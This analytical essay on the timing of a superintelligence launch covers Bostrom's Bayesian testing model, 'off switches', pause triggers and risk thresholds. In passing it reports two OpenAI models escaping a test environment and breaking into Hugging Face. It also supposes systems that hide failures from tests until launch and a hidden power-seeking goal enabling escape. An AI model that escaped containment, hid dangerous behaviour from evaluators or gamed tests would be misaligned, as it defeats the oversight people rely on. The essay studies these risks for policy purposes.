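People could not know at the start of a pause whether two years of work would make superintelligence much safer. They would learn this during the pause, as research succeeded or stalled and tests gave good or bad results. A pause of fixed length ignores that information. When the risk is uncertain, Bostrom therefore looks for the best policy rather than the best launch date. A policy here is a rule for whether to launch or keep waiting, given the evidence so far.

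### How the testing model works

Bostrom adds tests to his multiphase model, in which safety research makes its fastest progress just after developers build a system they could launch. At that moment the misalignment risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. People consider these seven levels equally likely, so their average estimate is 50 percent. Research then lowers the risk by the same proportion whatever its starting level.

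Researchers run a new test each time the risk falls by another 20 percent of its value. Bostrom schedules the tests by progress instead of by date because he thinks people learn how to probe a system as they learn how to make it safer. The chance that a system fails a test equals its risk at that moment, so a system with a 76 percent risk fails about three tests in four, and one with a 4 percent risk fails one in 25.

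After each result, people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each risk level by the chance that a system at that level would have produced the result, then dividing by the overall chance of the result. At the first test, every risk is 20 percent below its starting value, so the average has fallen from 50 to 40 percent and the overall chance of a pass is 60 percent. A system that started at 5 percent now has a 4 percent risk and passes 96 percent of the time. If the system passes, the probability that it started at 5 percent rises from 14.3 percent (one in seven) to 14.3 × 0.96 / 0.60, or 22.9 percent. The table shows this calculation for all seven levels.

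| Starting risk | Risk at the first test | Probability before the test | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 14.3% | 23.6% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 4% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 16% | 14.3% | 20.0% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 40% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 64% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| 95% | 76% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 27.1% |
| 99% | 79% | 14.3% | 5.0% | 28.3% |

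Passing the first test lowers the average risk from 40 to 24 percent, and failing it raises the average to 64 percent. If the system also passes the second test, the average falls to 13 percent.

People then choose between launching and waiting. Waiting brings more safety progress and perhaps another test, but some people die in the meantime. Bostrom finds the best choice by working backwards from the last possible date in steps of about 18 days. At each step he compares the value of launching now with the value of waiting and then acting on any later test results.

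### What the tests change

In Bostrom's first schedule, the system exists now, and research slows to 5 percent a year for five years after the rapid gains of the first 1.3 years. With tests, people wait an average of 1.4 years if the risk started at 1 percent and 8.9 years if it started at 99 percent. Without tests, they would have to choose one pause for all seven cases, and the best would be 3.9 years. Testing raises the average wait to about five years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent.

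Tests can also lead to earlier launches. If research during the five-year stage removes 10 percent of the risk a year instead of 5 percent, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years. The average risk at launch rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, but the time saved outweighs the added risk. Testing delays the average launch in four of Bostrom's eight schedules and brings it forward in the other four. It raises the expected value of the outcome in all eight, by between 0.06 and 3.6 percent.

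Bostrom attributes these small gains partly to how rare and insensitive his tests are. In the first schedule, the first four tests would come after about two months, seven months, 1.7 years and six years, and the fifth at about year 17. One test also provides little information about moderate risks, since a system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent.

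Better tests could be worth much more. In the running example, suppose the starting risk is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. Without a test, an average person with Bostrom's hazard should still wait 9.4 years, which gives them about 910 expected years of life. A perfect test on the first day would let people launch at once if the risk is 10 percent and wait 15 years if it is 90 percent, raising the expected years of life to about 1,030. The same test would raise humanity's chance of survival by less than half a percentage point, because someone concerned only with humanity's survival should wait more than 20 years in either case.

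### Building the brakes

Bostrom points out that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. Relatedly, Carlsmith thinks there is an especially strong case for "building the brakes", which means creating the option to restrain AI if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it.

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a launch would carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe and a 10 percent chance that it would carry a 50 percent risk, and that tests will show which before the launch. People who cannot stop have a 94 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. People who can stop launch at once in the safer case. In the more dangerous case, they first do 20 years of research that cuts the launch risk by 10 percent a year. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, this gives them a 92 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in that case. The ability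 to stop therefore raises their overall chance by about four percentage points, to 98 percent, even though they have only a 10 percent chance of using it.

Someone who expects AI to be safe could therefore still want brakes. If the tests recognized the danger only half the time, the brakes would lower the risk of catastrophe by about two percentage points instead of four. Idealized conditions assume that the brakes already exist and have no side effects. In practice, a system for stopping AI everywhere could create its own dangers, and in this example it would be worth building only if those dangers raised the risk of catastrophe by less than about four points.

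In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe the world will eventually need a halt. They argue that people who disagree should still want the switch, partly because the ability to monitor and restrict AI would also help against terrorism and other threats to national security.

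In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI, but they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Their reason, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, was that society "may need the option to buy time" to address emerging risks and strengthen oversight.

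Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. That is consistent with signing, since the ability to pause can be worth having long before a pause is justified. The tools would take time to build, and people who waited for proof of danger before starting might get that proof before the tools were ready.

### What should start a restraint

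The launch rule determines both when to start a restraint and when to end it, because under idealized conditions we can switch between the two without difficulty. Real agreements are hard to negotiate and revive, which is a reason not to start one over every worrying result or end one after a single good test.

Applying the rule requires evidence about how dangerous the next systems would be and how quickly research is making them safer. Most proposed triggers concern only the danger. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that AI developers pause when evaluations find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93 percent of whom agreed that the leading AI laboratories should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level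 of capability.

Capability is easier to test than misalignment, which makes it a convenient trigger for restraint. But a capability test shows how much harm a system could do if its goals were wrong, not how likely they are to be wrong. A restraint that began when AI reached some level of hacking skill might start at the right time, but the same test could not show when to end it, because the system would still have that skill after researchers had made it safe.

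People can also disagree about whether a trigger for restraint has been met. Nolan reports that OpenAI's policies define a "critical" level of danger at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. In July 2026, two of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Several outside experts thought this might have reached the critical level, but OpenAI had not confirmed it when Nolan wrote. A trigger is more useful if people agree beforehand on what would meet it and who decides.

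Evidence about the speed of research can matter as much as evidence of danger. Suppose that after five years of the running example the risk has fallen from 50 to 30 percent, and people then learn that further research will remove only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year. An average person with Bostrom's hazard should launch immediately, because a safer launch would probably come too late, but someone concerned with humanity's survival should keep waiting for more than a century.

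### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Whether uncertainty is a reason for delay depends on how people learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how quickly society should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might be very harmful. In their model, people learn about the harms over time, regardless of how much they use the technology. Sectors that wait still benefit from what everyone learns, so adoption should be gradual. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technological growth can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

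Joshua Gans argued in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that people may discover the harms of AI only by using it. In that case, restraint delays the discovery as well as the benefits. He found that this learning generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it when something goes wrong.

Whether to delay a system can depend on whether study can reveal its flaws before it is used. Suppose a system would bring benefits worth $1 trillion a year but has a one-in-ten chance of a flaw that would do $20 trillion of damage in the first year of full use. If a year of study would reveal the flaw, waiting costs $1 trillion and avoids an expected loss of $2 trillion. If only use can reveal it, waiting a year still costs $1 trillion, but people learn nothing about the flaw. They would do better to run the system in 1 percent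 of the economy, where the expected damage would be $20 billion if damage is proportional to use.

The last condition is crucial for superintelligence. If the flaw is a hidden goal of taking power, even a small deployment might let the system escape, so the trial would risk the full damage. People might learn that the system was dangerous only when it was too late to withdraw it. Gans's argument is much stronger for weaker systems, whose failures people can survive and study. People learned something about how AI agents behave from the Hugging Face incident, and Nolan reports that it seemed to cause widespread alarm inside and outside the companies. A civilization could therefore use weaker systems quite freely to learn about their harms and still refuse to do the same with superintelligence. As with a pause just short of superintelligence, how far those lessons would apply to superintelligence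 depends on whether the weaker systems fail in the same ways.

### Standards for ending a restraint

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

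A scientific consensus would be good evidence that the risk is low, but it may not show when waiting stops being worthwhile. If nine researchers in ten put the risk at 0.1 percent and the other one puts it at 30 percent, their average is about 3 percent. The launch rule is to compare that average with what another year of waiting would achieve. A consensus would require most of the researchers who think the risk is high to change their minds, which could take decades even if research had stopped lowering the risk.

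The launch model leaves out the objection that a launch exposes people to danger without their consent. Requiring public support partly answers that objection, but a healthy majority could keep refusing a launch that would save people who are dying. Someone who thinks consent matters for its own sake could still accept a later launch than the formula gives, knowing that more people may die waiting for it.

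Other proposals require more certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty has no end date. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without risks such as extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. People would still have access to current, safe AI. Taken literally, a standard of no risk would never allow a launch. Barnett and Scher use the softer phrase "justified confidence", but they warn that reaching it could take decades of research. Waiting decades could be right, since the best delay for humanity in the running example is 38 years, but that depends on whether the research is still making progress.

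In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws suggested that the leading developers coordinate until progress on safety has demonstrably outpaced the race for capability. This relative standard accounts for the rate of progress, which most other standards ignore. But safety research could move faster than capabilities research and still leave a 30 percent risk, or move slowly because little risk remained.

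Carlsmith prefers approval in stages. Before each new step, a developer would give a neutral third party a safety case, a detailed argument with evidence that the step is safe enough. He thinks the argument should be at least as thorough as those that regulators require for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that it should be illegal to proceed without approval. The standards could change, for example if an unapproved project elsewhere was catching up. Bostrom agrees that such rules might be better in theory than a ban, but thinks sensible criteria could be difficult to write precisely enough.

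Stages let people learn from each one before deciding on the next. But the risks add up, so a standard strict enough for a single launch can be too weak for a series of them. If regulators approved ten steps in a row, each with an independent 1 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the total risk would be almost 10 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, they would have to limit the risk at each step to about 0.1 percent.

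### Whether a 1 percent risk justifies restraint

Carlsmith objects to very high absolute standards, such as a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus. He thinks they don't account for the existential risk that accumulates during a pause, and that people should keep weighing the benefits of further delay against its harms.

With a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, whether a 1 percent misalignment risk justifies more delay depends almost entirely on how fast research is lowering that risk. The launch threshold is about 0.9 percent if research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, and about 9 percent if it removes 1 percent. At a 1 percent risk, another year of delay is worthwhile only if research would remove at least 9.4 percent of the risk in that year. At a 0.1 percent risk, research would have to remove about 63 percent.

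The table shows what happens if people start at a 50 percent risk and refuse to launch until the risk has fallen to a given level, assuming that research keeps its pace throughout. That assumption becomes very unlikely over centuries.

| Highest risk allowed at launch | Wait at 10% yearly progress | Humanity's chance of a good outcome | Wait at 1% yearly progress | Humanity's chance of a good outcome |
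|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 50% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 15 years | 89% | 160 years | 77% |
| 1% | 37 years | 95% | 389 years | 67% |
| 0.1% | 59 years | 94% | 618 years | 54% |
| 1 in a million | 125 years | 88% | 1,306 years | 27% |

If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, waiting to launch until the risk falls to 1 percent is almost exactly right. If research removes only 1 percent a year, waiting for the same level lowers humanity's chance of a good outcome by about ten percentage points compared with launching at a 10 percent risk. At that slower rate, waiting for a one-in-a-million risk would be even worse than launching at the start with a 50 percent risk. Even a formal proof could not reduce the risk to zero, since someone might have made a mistake in describing the system or in defining what counts as safe.

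Carlsmith is therefore right that no fixed number can be correct at every speed, but 1 percent is reasonable if research is going well. It would be too lenient if research were very fast. If the risk were halving every year, for example, people should wait until it had fallen to about 0.14 percent. The threshold also depends on the hazard, which is uncertain. At 10 percent yearly progress, the threshold would be 2.8 percent if the hazard were three times as high and 0.3 percent if it were a third as high.

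In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, the post that set out his timing rule, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept much larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. For example, a company might refuse to launch a system that would almost certainly kill everyone, but launch it once better techniques had lowered the risk to 30 percent.

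A strict standard would be much worse for people alive today. In the running example with Bostrom's hazard, an average person has a 64 percent chance of living to see a successful launch if it happens on the best date for them. Waiting until the risk fell to 1 percent would lower that chance to 39 percent, and waiting for 0.1 percent would lower it to 23 percent. An advocate of a 1 percent standard therefore needs to give considerable weight to future generations or doubt the death rate used in these figures.

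### Reasons to demand more than the formula does

Estimates of misalignment risk are unreliable, so people may need to require an estimate below the threshold. Suppose an analysis puts the risk at 1 percent, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the true risk is 30 percent. The overall risk is then about 4 percent. Underestimates matter more than overestimates here because the true risk can be far above 1 percent but at most one percentage point below it. This is a reason to account for possible mistakes when estimating the risk, but not to wait for certainty. Further delay would help only if it lowered the risk or exposed a mistake in the analysis.

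Tests can also mislead, because a system that recognized them could behave well until the launch. Bostrom's model instead gives every dangerous system a fixed chance of revealing itself. If systems hid half of their failures at the first test, a pass would lower the average risk from 40 percent to 34 percent, rather than to 24 percent. People who did not know about the hiding would underestimate the risk by ten percentage points. If dangerous systems always passed, a pass would provide no evidence of safety. Developers could create a similar problem by adjusting a system until it passed, since this might remove the visible failures and leave the rest. People should therefore keep some tests secret and give less weight to repeated passes of the same kind.

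A further reply is that people can end a pause at any time but cannot undo a launch. Suppose a system has a 4 percent chance of containing a flaw that would make it 50 percent risky, and is safe without the flaw. The average risk is 2 percent. If research made no progress in the coming year, the ordinary rule would favour launching immediately, with a 98 percent chance of success. But suppose a decisive test will be ready in a year, and people could do 20 years of successful research if it found the flaw. Waiting for the test would raise the chance of success to 99.6 percent and expose humanity to only 0.1 percent of extra risk. The expected test justifies the delay even though nothing is making the system safer yet.

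The permanence of a launch is an extra reason for delay only if a test might change the decision, because the formula already counts the catastrophe as a total loss. Waiting also does permanent harm, since people die during a pause and a catastrophe from another source would be just as permanent.

The people who decide may also be biased. Bostrom notes that some could want to hurry for glory, profit or influence. They might choose favourable estimates and claim the formula supports a launch. A simple standard that others set in advance would be harder to argue away than a case-by-case judgement about harms and benefits.

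But bias can also favour delay. Bostrom compares the launch to getting into cold water. A swimmer who has decided to go in may keep putting it off because the discomfort is immediate and the pleasure comes later. Ordinary discounting would explain this only if the swimmer's discount rate were around 50 percent a minute. Decision-makers might likewise postpone the launch each time its date arrived. The idealized conditions exclude this, but it is a real danger for an international body with wide discretion over timing.

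Launching too early usually reduces humanity's chance of survival more than launching too late. In the running example, launching at ten times the correct threshold, at a risk of 9.4 percent, lowers the chance of a good outcome by about six percentage points. Waiting until the risk is a tenth of the threshold lowers it by just over one point, and waiting until it is a hundredth lowers it by about three. Someone who is unsure of the estimates and cares mostly about the long-term future therefore has good reason to err toward a stricter standard, provided that research doesn't slow down.

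The balance is different for people alive today. With Bostrom's hazard, an average person who waits for a tenth of their own threshold gets about 650 expected years of life, compared with 700 from launching now at a 50 percent risk. A strict standard would be safer for both groups if it had to be reviewed whenever research slowed, because most of the harm from strictness comes from waiting for progress that has stopped.
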